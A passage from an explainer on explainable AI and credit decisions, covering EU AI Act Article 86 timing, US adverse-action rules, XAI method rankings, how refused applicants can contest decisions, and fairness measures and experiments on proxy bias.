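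At least one litigant has tried to use Article 86 much more widely. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a case in which a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the company's automatic fee calculation fell under the article. In November 2024 the Bulgarian court sent the CJEU 17 questions. The first, set out in the CJEU's *YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), was whether the customer had a right to know which elements and parameters had produced his invoices. The argument looks weak, because Annex III does not list phone bill calculation.

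### Does Article 86 have any effect before December 2027?

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Act became generally applicable. A few weeks earlier, Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026) had adopted an amendment postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. It delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the amendment does not change it, so it has formally applied since August 2026.

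Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, Article 6(2), is in the postponed part. This is not conclusive, because someone could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The stronger reason comes from the amended Article 111(2). If a high-risk system is placed on the market before Chapter III's rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, the Act binds its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Every credit-scoring system now in use falls into this group, so its deployer does not yet seem to have duties under Article 86. The exception for bans on certain AI practices does not help Ana, because ordinary credit scoring is not a banned practice.

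On the same reading, the gap could last well beyond 2027. If the lender keeps using a system that was on the market before the deadline and nobody changes its design significantly, Article 86 might never apply to it. The preamble to the amendment also allows providers to keep supplying new copies of the same model without additional obligations. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed significantly. A court could reject this reading, but a person who wants an explanation now would do better to rely on the GDPR or, for a loan, the credit directive.

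### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Citing internal policies or a failure to reach the required score is not enough. These rules apply whether a person, a computer or both made the decision.

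However, the official commentary on Regulation B calls for less detail than the CJEU does. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Missed payment" could be a sufficient reason even if Ana never learned how many points she lost for it.

The commentary also describes acceptable ways to select the reasons from a credit score. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For Ana's formula, this gives the same numbers as SHAP. The lender can instead compare her with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose that, on average, those applicants earn 3,200 euros a month, have missed 0.2 payments and have lived at their addresses for one year, which gives an average score of 31.

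| Input | Ana compared with all applicants | Ana compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | −5 | −2 |
| Missed payments | −9 | −12 |
| Years at address | −4 | +6 |

The missed payment ranks first in both comparisons, but Ana's address is a reason for refusal in one and counts in her favour in the other. The commentary allows a lender to use either comparison, so even a law that requires specific reasons allows the selective explanations that worried Bordt and colleagues.

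In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, issued a circular stating that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but did not change the Act or Regulation B, so telling an applicant that the model is too complex to explain still does not count as giving a specific reason.

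No federal law gives Americans a comparable right across employment, housing and health care. In 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, which required deployers to state the principal reasons for adverse decisions in these and other areas, including how the AI system contributed. Lawmakers postponed the law's effective date and returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 26-189.

### Which XAI methods suit the AI Act's duties?

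None of these laws requires a particular XAI method. Sovrano and colleagues tried to identify the most useful methods for the AI Act's duties. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then decided which properties each duty requires. They read Article 86 as requiring a short, stable explanation that includes all the influential inputs and no others. They treated resistance to manipulation as partly required and gave it half weight. They did not think Article 86 requires the explanation to cover the model's full reasoning.

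Each method's score is the average of its results for faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, where a rating of 5 counts as 1. SHAP received 5 for both aspects of faithfulness, 4 for stability, 4 for resistance to manipulation and 3 for brevity. Its score is therefore

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

The same calculation gives these results for four of the methods, including Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, and DiCE, a tool that searches for counterfactuals:

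| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the instructions that providers must give deployers (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76). For Article 86, Sovrano and colleagues suggest using a faithful method such as SHAP as the basis and adding counterfactuals or simple rules when the audience needs something easier to read.

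The scores are based on expert judgement. ChatGPT produced the first ratings from the researchers' guidelines, and the researchers then reviewed the literature and changed every rating. They warn that the scores do not prove legal compliance. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this test did not vary the ratings. If SHAP's two faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, its score would fall to 0.67, the same as DiCE's.

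A lower rating would be defensible for some purposes. SHAP did badly when Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether it could predict how a model responds to a change, the kind of information the CJEU suggested giving to CK. For a lender answering Ana under the GDPR, a few checked counterfactuals and a list of the data it used may be safer than the highest-scoring method. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which no XAI method can supply because it depends on what the loan officer did with the score.

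## Whether an explanation lets a person challenge a decision

A letter can meet the lender's legal duties without helping Ana reverse a wrong decision. Suppose it lists the data the lender used and the three changes that would each have got her the loan. How much the letter helps her depends on whether she accepts the refusal or thinks it was a mistake.

### Recourse and contestability

If Ana accepts the refusal, she needs recourse, meaning steps she can take to get a better decision from the same system later. If she thinks the lender was wrong about her, she needs contestability, which Huang and Grote say aims to change a past decision rather than a future one.

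Challenging a decision often depends on knowing about inputs that nobody can change, while recourse requires information about inputs that the person can change. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji is turned down for a job he would have got if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. Software that searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might report only the experience. That would help Kenji plan, but it would hide his grounds for demanding that the employer revoke the decision.

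Recourse also puts the burden on the applicant. If Ana never missed a payment, advising her to earn 700 euros more a month makes her compensate for the lender's mistake.

Even for recourse, a counterfactual is not enough, because acting to change one input can change others. Ana would have got the loan with an income of 3,700 euros if nothing else had changed. But if she has to move house to take a job at that salary, her years at her address fall to zero and her score becomes 37 − 15 + 0 = 22, a point lower than before. She would then need an income of 4,500 euros. Karimi and colleagues, whom Huang and Grote cite, therefore recommend modelling how inputs affect one another and searching for the easiest action that would work, instead of the smallest change in the data.

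### What makes a decision wrong

To challenge a decision as wrong, Ana needs a standard of correctness. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines correctness by the decision-maker's own aims. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so the normatively correct decision is to approve Ana if she would repay and refuse her if she wouldn't.

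Nobody can observe this in advance, so the lender has to rely on probabilities and choose how much risk to accept. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability for people with Ana's true data:

Approve if P(Y = 1 | X = x) > τ

Here Y = 1 means the person would repay, x is her data and τ is the lender's threshold. In practice, the lender uses the model's estimate of this probability and the data in its file, either of which may be wrong.

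Suppose the lender requires a chance of repayment above 80%. If 85% of people with Ana's data repay, refusing her is epistemically incorrect. If only 70% do, refusing her is epistemically correct, but still normatively incorrect if Ana is one of the 70% who would repay.

A lender could correctly apply an unjust policy, so "correct" here does not mean morally right. Freiesleben and colleagues leave ethical objections such as discrimination to other work. Their narrow standard is useful in negotiation, where people settle most disputes without going to court, because a lender can hardly reject its own aims.

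### Why explanations reveal only nearby errors

Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that explanations can support a challenge when they conflict with human intuition. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example based on the German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. Few people would expect asking for more money to help. The tree was correct in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%, so the applicant might seem to have a strong case.

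However, Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not enough to overturn a decision, even when the intuition is sound. They consider three kinds of intuition, each with the explanation method most likely to expose a conflict:

| Intuition | Explanation | What a conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision | Counterfactual | The model decides wrongly about this person or someone similar |
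| Improving one input should not lower the estimated chance of repayment | LIME | The model's estimate is wrong for this person or someone similar |
| Certain facts are sufficient for a decision | Anchors | The model decides wrongly about this person or someone similar |

The results for LIME and Anchors also have technical conditions. For example, LIME's simple model must fit the complex one closely enough.

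One of their counterexamples shows why a conflict with a counterfactual isn't conclusive. In it, a lender knows a single number x between 0 and 1 about each applicant, and x also equals the applicant's true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve people whose chance is above 50%. Its model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

| | Refused applicant | Her counterfactual |
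|---|---|---|
| x | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| True chance of repaying | 20% | 26% |
| Model's estimate | 40% | 52% |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Approve |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse |

(Freiesleben and colleagues use 0.25 for the counterfactual, which falls exactly on the threshold.) The applicant can truthfully complain that the model would treat an almost identical person differently. She has found a real error, but the error is that the model would approve the other person, and it was right to refuse her. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding one nearby is weak evidence that a particular decision was wrong.

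The argument is less convincing for intuitions about sufficient reasons. Suppose anyone who earns 3,500 euros and has never missed a payment should get a loan. If the lender refuses an applicant who meets both conditions, its decision about her is wrong, not just a decision about someone similar. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample for Anchors does not cover this, because the person in it falls outside the rule. Still, the applicant could make her case with the rule and the refusal alone, without an explanation. Their doubts about explanations therefore still hold, even though intuition can sometimes prove more than they allow.

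Huang and Grote are more optimistic, partly because they set a lower standard for contestability. They require enough evidence to trigger a review, which is less than the evidence needed to overturn a decision. An applicant who would have got a loan by asking for more money surely deserves to have a person look at her file. An explanation can therefore help her start a challenge even if she needs other evidence to win it.

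### Evidence that could reverse the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could win the case: incorrect data, disagreement between equally good models, and overlooked facts.

Incorrect data is the simplest ground for a challenge. If the lender recorded Ana's missed payment by mistake, her corrected score is 38 and she should have got the loan. To deny this, the lender would have to question its own formula. But the correction must change the outcome. If the lender's only mistake was recording that Ana had lived at her address for four years instead of five, her score would rise to 25 and the lender would still refuse her.

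Counterfactuals are an unreliable way to find these mistakes. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. Only a counterfactual about the ratio would expose the error. Likewise, if the lender told Ana only that she needed an income of 3,700 euros, she would not discover the false record of a missed payment. It is easier and more reliable to show people their data and ask whether it is right.

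Disagreement between equally good models is called predictive multiplicity. Building a model involves choices that the data do not settle, including the random numbers used to start the training. Suppose the software firm could have sold the lender this formula instead, with a pass mark of 28:

Score = 12 × monthly income in thousand euros − 12 × missed payments + years at current address

Under the other formula, Ana scores 36 − 12 + 4 = 28, so she would get the loan. If the two formulas predict repayment equally well, the lender refused her only because the firm happened to choose one over the other.

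A single alternative proves little, because someone who wanted to help Ana could keep searching until they found one that approved her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the lender to sample many models at random from those that the same development process could have produced, without looking at Ana's data, and tell her how they split. Suppose 14 of 20 models refuse her and 6 approve her. If these shares are typical, a model drawn from this process is wrong about Ana 30% of the time if the correct decision is to refuse her, and 70% of the time if it is to approve her. Either way:

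P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3

This assumes that Ana's data are correct. It also describes the process of choosing a model, so it does not mean that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusing her is correct, the lender's model made no mistake, no matter how many other models disagree. The bound would be the same if 14 models approved her and 6 refused. The split is a good reason for a loan officer to review her file, but it doesn't show that she should get the loan.

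The third kind of evidence concerns facts that the formula doesn't use. Ana might have 15,000 euros in savings, which the lender never asked about. Refusing her could be epistemically correct given her income, missed payments and years at her address, but incorrect given her savings as well. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this evidence to the drafts and handwritten notes that a student accused of cheating produces. Such evidence is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision is normatively incorrect.

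They support this with a theorem that an optimal model with more information makes no more wrong decisions, on average, than one with less. They state it for any threshold, but it is guaranteed only at 50%. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and a group of applicants each have an 85% chance. It approves them all, and 15% of its decisions are wrong. New information then splits them into two equal groups, with chances of 95% and 75%. The lender now refuses the second group, most of whom would have repaid, so 40% of its decisions are wrong. It may still prefer this, since a default costs more than a lost customer.

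The lender should still consider Ana's savings, but the example shows that collecting more data about everyone could lead to more wrongful refusals. In practice, the lender has no model of how much savings improve an applicant's chances, so Ana has to persuade a loan officer that hers are enough.

### Letting people test their own cases

Ana may not know whether she has any of this evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if querying, as do Huang and Grote. It would let her submit a limited number of altered applications and see the results. She could enter zero missed payments and find that she would have passed. She could also add years at her address and see how much that mattered, even if the lender's letter didn't mention it.

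Huang and Grote want the affected person to choose the queries because an organisation that chooses them can avoid the awkward ones, and because people know things about themselves that the organisation does not. In their example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the risk would not be high if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron. Once the counterfactual has shown him the pattern, he can dispute it by pointing to his diagnosis.

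Most people wouldn't know enough to make that connection. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient who knows everything about her own life but can't tell which part explains her headaches. Huang and Grote therefore take up Vredenburgh's idea of case workers, who would help people choose their queries. Someone with five queries might test the most likely suspicions first, or spread the queries across different kinds of information.

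A system has to limit what-if queries because repeated queries can reveal private data or let someone copy the model. What-if queries also work only for information the model uses, so Ana can't test the effect of her savings if the formula doesn't include them.

### Legal justification instead of technical explanation

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that people refused credit need a legal justification more than a technical explanation. He thinks XAI methods mainly serve developers, and cites research in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the results of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. Sending such results to consumers could turn the right to explanation into a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply formally but nobody can use what they provide.

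Górski's argument depends on the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. He gives the example of a judge who relies on an expert witness but must do more than say that the expert decided the matter. He thinks a bank should likewise have to do more than cite a credit score.

A justification should set out the facts of the case, identify the relevant law and contract terms, and connect them in a logical argument. Górski also cites European guidelines that call for organisations to explain which categories of data they use, why those categories are relevant, and how they use them to reach a decision. Ana's lender might cite its duty to assess whether she can repay, state that it has found people with missed payments more likely to default, and identify the month in which it thinks she missed one. She could then dispute the missed payment, the statistical claim or its relevance.

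This could give Ana grounds that no feature attribution would provide. As Górski notes, the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Ana could ask why her years at one address count as such information.

The main risk is that a justification can be persuasive without giving the real reason. A lender could refuse Ana because of her address and then write a convincing argument about her missed payment. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications, checked against logical rules. This could make the problem worse, because such models can write convincing text that omits the deciding factor. His proposal works best as an addition to a faithful explanation. The lender should have to justify the factors it actually used, and tests of the lender's model should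 confirm that it used them.

### What this would cost the lender

None of these three papers puts a price on its proposals, but the work involved differs considerably:

| What the lender provides | Main work | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| The data it used about Ana | Sending a copy and checking her corrections | Few |
| The split among equally good models | Building and vetting many models | More disputes from borderline applicants |
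| What-if queries | Building an interface and limiting its use | Competitors may learn the formula |
| Review of extra evidence | A loan officer's time for each challenge | Officers may judge similar evidence differently |
| A case worker | A trained adviser's time | The adviser needs access to a confidential model |
| A legal justification | Writing reasons for the policy and applying them to each case | Weak reasons become visible |

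Showing people their data probably achieves the most for the effort, because the lender already holds the data and a correction can settle the case. Reviewing extra evidence takes more staff time as more people submit it. If the lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year, 5% of them send new evidence and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 250 hours a year. The lender could reduce this by offering reviews mainly to people whose cases are uncertain, where Freiesleben and colleagues argue that extra evidence matters most.

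What-if queries take little computation, but they could reveal the formula. If the lender returned exact scores, anyone could work out Ana's formula from four queries: a starting case and one change to each of the three inputs. Returning only "approved" or "refused" would slow this down. Huang and Grote also warn that people who already have advantages may be best able to use such knowledge to game the system.

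Most of these objections concern secret or complex models. If the lender published its formula, Ana could work out as many what-if cases as she liked by hand. Freiesleben and colleagues add that if an organisation can't afford to support challenges, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all.

### When explanations discourage appeals

People can also respond to an explanation by deciding not to challenge the decision. Researchers at UCD Michael Smurfit Graduate Business School and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives these results on seven-point scales:

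| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Explanations clearly had an effect, and a sense of being respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. But emotional confidence stayed below the middle of the scale, and participants who got an explanation still leaned towards appealing, so the release's headline, that people trust these rulings if someone explains the AI, is too strong.

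The reported results do not separate correct rulings from wrong ones, so they do not show whether the fall in appeals is desirable. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds. If half the people in each group appeal, 50 wrong rulings stand and the court hears 450 appeals against correct ones. If explanations reduce the appeal rate to 40% for both correct and wrong rulings, the court avoids 90 unnecessary appeals but leaves ten more wrong rulings in place. A good explanation would reduce appeals against correct rulings while helping people recognise when the ruling against them is wrong.

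Appeals may also have value beyond correcting errors. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) examine several theories of fair procedure and connect contesting a ruling with respect for people's dignity. On this view, an explanation that hides a person's grounds for appeal fails to respect her, even if it makes her feel respected. But there is nothing wrong with her reading an honest explanation and choosing not to appeal.

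People may also behave differently when their own money or liberty is at stake than when they respond to an imagined ruling. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose cases went through them. According to the foundation's *AI and justice policy brief* (2026), limited UK evidence suggests that even modest AI assistance makes a process seem less fair and transparent to the public, but some international evidence indicates that groups who already distrust the system may see AI as a chance to improve it.

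A court or lender could test its explanations by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody challenged. It could then compare how often people challenged incorrect decisions when they had received an explanation and when they had not. If explanations made people less likely to challenge incorrect decisions, any trust the explanations added would be a reason for concern.

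## What explanations show about discrimination

The lender could discriminate even if its letter to Ana were accurate, complete and easy to challenge. Discrimination often appears only as a pattern across many decisions, so detecting it requires comparing groups of applicants.

Suppose half the lender's applicants were born abroad, and birthplace is a protected characteristic. Those born abroad have lived at their current address for 3 years on average, and the others for 9. If the two groups are alike in income and missed payments, their average scores differ by 2 × (9 − 3) = 12 points. The formula doesn't use birthplace, but years at address is a proxy for it, an input that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it.

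### How to measure fairness between groups

Suppose the lender approves 65 of every 100 applicants born abroad and 90 of every 100 others. The simplest measure, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(approved | born abroad) = P(approved | others)

Here the ratio of the two rates is 65/90 = 0.72. US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, according to *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023).

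A fixed threshold is unreliable for small groups. If the lender had only ten applicants born abroad and ten others, and approved nine of the others, approving eight of those born abroad would give a ratio of 0.89 and approving seven would give 0.78, so a single decision would determine whether the lender passed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* therefore recommends statistical tests that take the size of each group into account. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of 25 percentage points.

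Demographic parity also ignores whether applicants would repay. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that an organisation can satisfy it by selecting unqualified people from the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity avoids this by requiring only that the lender approve the same share of people who would repay in each group. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people who would not repay.

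Calibration concerns what a score means. It requires that people with the same score be equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to.

### The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility theorem

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score used in US courts to predict re-arrest, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label was about equally accurate for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received it were arrested again.

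Both sides could be right, because they used different measures. The lender could have the same dispute. Suppose somebody knew which applicants would repay, including those the lender refused:

| | Born abroad | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 66 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Approved | 65 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 52 of 65 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 14 of 35 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
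| Good applicants wrongly refused | 14 of 66 (21%) | 4 of 76 (5%) |
| Bad applicants wrongly approved | 13 of 34 (38%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |

The lender can argue that approval means the same thing for applicants born abroad and those born in the country, since 80% of approved applicants in each group repay. An applicant born abroad can respond that, among applicants who would repay, the lender refuses those born abroad four times as often as the others.

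Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. When base rates differ (here, the shares who would repay), a system cannot have both calibration and equal error rates unless it predicts perfectly. For yes-or-no decisions the proof is short. Let a be the share of approved applicants who repay and r the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Calibration makes a and r the same in both groups. If the lender approves a share s of a group, then in that group

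Base rate = sa + (1 − s)r

Good applicants wrongly refused = (1 − s)r / [sa + (1 − s)r]

Bad applicants wrongly approved = s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − r)]

If approved applicants repay more often than refused ones would have, then by the first equation, groups with different base rates must have different approval rates. As the approval rate s rises, the rate of wrongful refusals falls unless no refused applicant would have repaid (r = 0), and the rate of wrongful approvals rises unless every approved applicant repays (a = 1). Both rates can therefore match across these groups only if the lender never makes a mistake.

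Real lenders make mistakes, so somebody has to decide which measure of fairness matters most. That means judging whether it is worse to refuse a good applicant or to let a score mean different things for different groups. This is a question about values, and no explanation of how a model reached its outputs can settle it.

### Using attributions to find a proxy

Ana's SHAP value for years at address is −4 because she has lived at her address for four years and the average applicant for six. The average would also be six if both groups had lived at their addresses equally long. So her explanation would be the same, and equally correct, whether the lender approved the groups at equal rates or at a ratio of 0.72. To find the gap in approval rates, the lender needs the decisions on many applicants and each applicant's group.

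Once the lender knows about the gap, attributions can help to trace its cause. It can average each input's SHAP value within each group:

| Input | Born abroad | Others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Years at address | −6 | +6 | 12 |

An applicant's SHAP values add up to her score minus the average score. The differences in the last column therefore add up to the gap in average scores, and years at address accounts for all of that gap.

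The lender approves people rather than average scores, however, and a gap in scores may have a large or small effect on approvals. Daish and colleagues describe a method that works on the fairness measure itself. The lender calculates the gap S between the groups, shuffles one input at random among all applicants, runs the model again and recalculates the gap. After K shuffles, input j's contribution is

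iⱼ = S − (1/K) Σ Sₖⱼ

where Sₖⱼ is the gap after the kth shuffle of input j. The lender's gap in approval rates is 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25. If the groups really are alike in income and missed payments, shuffling the years at address would reduce the gap to about zero, so years at address would get a contribution of about 0.25.

These methods look for the cause of a gap in outcomes, but a model can treat groups differently without producing one. It might favour a group through one input and penalise it through another, so the effects cancel out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes a test for this called the Equal Treatment Inspector. An auditor trains a second model to predict each person's group from their Shapley values alone. If it predicts better than chance, the original model is using information tied to group membership. For the lender, the second model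 would learn that a negative Shapley value for years at address suggests an applicant was born abroad, and it would predict that Ana was, whether or not she was.

This test would also flag income if the groups had different incomes, though most people accept that a lender may consider income. Another test in the same work checks whether a ranking still depends on group membership among people who are alike in every relevant input. The lender's formula passes if years at address counts as relevant, because applicants with identical inputs always get identical scores, and fails otherwise. The auditor therefore has to decide whether years at address is relevant before running the test.

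### Claims that explanations make AI fairer

Many organisations expect more from explanations than help with tracing a known gap. Pi reports that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address XAI also discuss fairness. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) examined the research behind this expectation in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. They collected 175 articles published since 2016 and sorted their claims into seven types:

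- XAI helps to achieve fairness in general
- it lets people report whether a model meets a formal measure of fairness
- it lets them find the sources of unfairness
- it lets them reduce unfairness
- it informs their judgement of whether a system is fair
- it makes them see a system as fairer
- it lets them apply their own ideas of fairness

Deck and colleagues found three common faults in claims about explainable AI (XAI) and fairness. Many claims are vague, such as the claim that understanding a system is a "precondition" for its fairness. An auditor can calculate some fairness measures from outcomes without understanding the system. Other claims call something unfair without giving a moral reason, and some overstate what XAI methods can do.

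The most important example of the last fault is using feature attributions to show that a model is not biased. Some articles treat a low attribution for a sensitive input, such as gender, as a guarantee of demographic parity. Deck and colleagues reply that a low attribution is neither sufficient nor necessary for group fairness. The lender's approval ratio is 0.72 even though birthplace has no influence of its own on the score, so a low attribution isn't sufficient.

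A model also doesn't have to ignore sensitive characteristics to be fair, and using one can sometimes make it fairer. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests for college admission. Richer students can pay for training and retake the test, so the same result may predict different things for different groups, and a model that ignores the group will get some students wrong. Similarly, three years at one address may indicate an unsettled life for somebody who grew up nearby, but stability for somebody who arrived three years ago. A model with data on who arrived recently could distinguish these cases, though using birthplace in this way might be unlawful.

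Mitigation methods can fail for the same reason. Some researchers use LIME to detect when a model relies on a sensitive input, then remove that input. This leaves the proxies for it in place and may remove information that was helping the disadvantaged group.

Deck and colleagues also question whether explanations should aim to make people see a system as fairer. They cite an experiment in which explanations raised participants' ratings of fairness even though the scenario presented the model as unfair. They argue that explanations should instead lead people to judge accurately whether a system is fair.

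A shortage of suitable tools may be part of the problem. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) evaluated prominent XAI tools and found that many lacked features that could be critical for detecting bias. A tool that calculated approval rates by group alongside its attributions would at least show the loan officer that the rates differed.

### Do explanations help people correct biased advice?

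People's existing opinions affect whether an explanation helps them notice bias, which matters to a lender who hopes loan officers will overrule biased scores. In *Explaining Models* (2019), explanations of single cases exposed unfair differences between cases better than general descriptions of the model did. Explanations showing how changing one input would affect the prediction were the most effective at exposing that input's unfair influence, but only for people who already thought using the input was unfair. General descriptions made people who already trusted machine learning even more confident that the system was fair.

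Noticing bias is also different from correcting it. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested both. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with advice from an AI system whose mistakes followed gender stereotypes. Some saw no explanation. Others saw the words that had most influenced the system, highlighted by LIME. These were gendered words for one group and job-relevant words for another. The advice was the same in both groups, so only the explanations differed.

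In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas, Gallaga reports that participants who saw gendered words thought the system less fair and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words. But those overrides were no more accurate, because participants reclassified more women as professors whether or not the advice had been wrong. This reduced the difference in error rates between men and women without reducing the number of errors. Job-related words made participants more likely to accept stereotyped mistakes and increased the difference in error rates.

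This is a bad sign for Ana's lender, because "years at address" seems sensible for a lender to consider. Goyal and colleagues tested proxies directly by asking 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. They used real microloan records, to which they had added an invented gender or university. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so university was a proxy for gender. In each round of ten applicants, a model predicted that 40% of the women and 60% of the men would repay on time, a ratio of 0.67. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to the model's prediction.

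Participants were more likely to notice that the model was unfair when the chart included gender, but not when it included university. In both cases they accepted fewer women than participants who saw no chart, so their decisions became less equal. Their accuracy improved, partly because Goyal and colleagues had built the data so that women repaid less often, which meant that following the biased model led to more correct decisions.

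After the first round, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had failed the 80% rule. They also told some participants in the university groups which universities were associated with women. For proxy bias, the results were:

| What participants received | Recognising the unfairness | Equality of their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Chart only | No significant change | Worse |
| Failed 80% rule, no chart | No significant change | No significant change |
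| Failed 80% rule and link to gender, no chart | Better | No significant change |
| Both disclosures, with chart | Better | Better |

The first row compares people who saw a chart with people who did not. The other rows compare people's decisions before and after the disclosures, so the gain in the last row may partly reverse the harm the chart had done. Even so, the result suggests that an explanation of a proxy becomes useful when people also know about the gap and how the proxy relates to the group. The loan officer would need to see the attribution for years at address, the approval ratio of 0.72, and the averages of 3 years for applicants born abroad and 9 for others.

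Daish and colleagues took a more direct approach and explained the bias itself. They asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole to candidates with invented profiles. Participants decided alone, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias, in varying orders. The researchers made up the advice and the charts to control both. For each participant, they measured the difference between the shares of Black and white candidates who were denied parole. This gap was smallest when participants saw the charts, and the researchers conclude that such explanations improve fairness.

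The number of decisions offers another explanation. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts. Because the researchers ignored the direction of each gap, random variation could not cancel out across participants, and random variation is larger when people make fewer decisions. A person who decided every case by tossing a coin would, on average, show these gaps:

| | Decisions | Average gap found | Expected from coin tosses |
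|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With AI advice | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With advice and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found that the difference in the number of decisions had no significant effect. But the figures are so close to those from coin tosses that the experiment provides little evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the charts (57%) as without them (59%), and found the system harder to use with them. A better test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition.

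These experiments used online participants or other non-experts, and trained loan officers might do better. Until somebody shows that they do, a lender should not count on explanations to make its officers correct a biased score. Measuring the gap and changing the formula would be safer.

### Explanations can be worse for some groups

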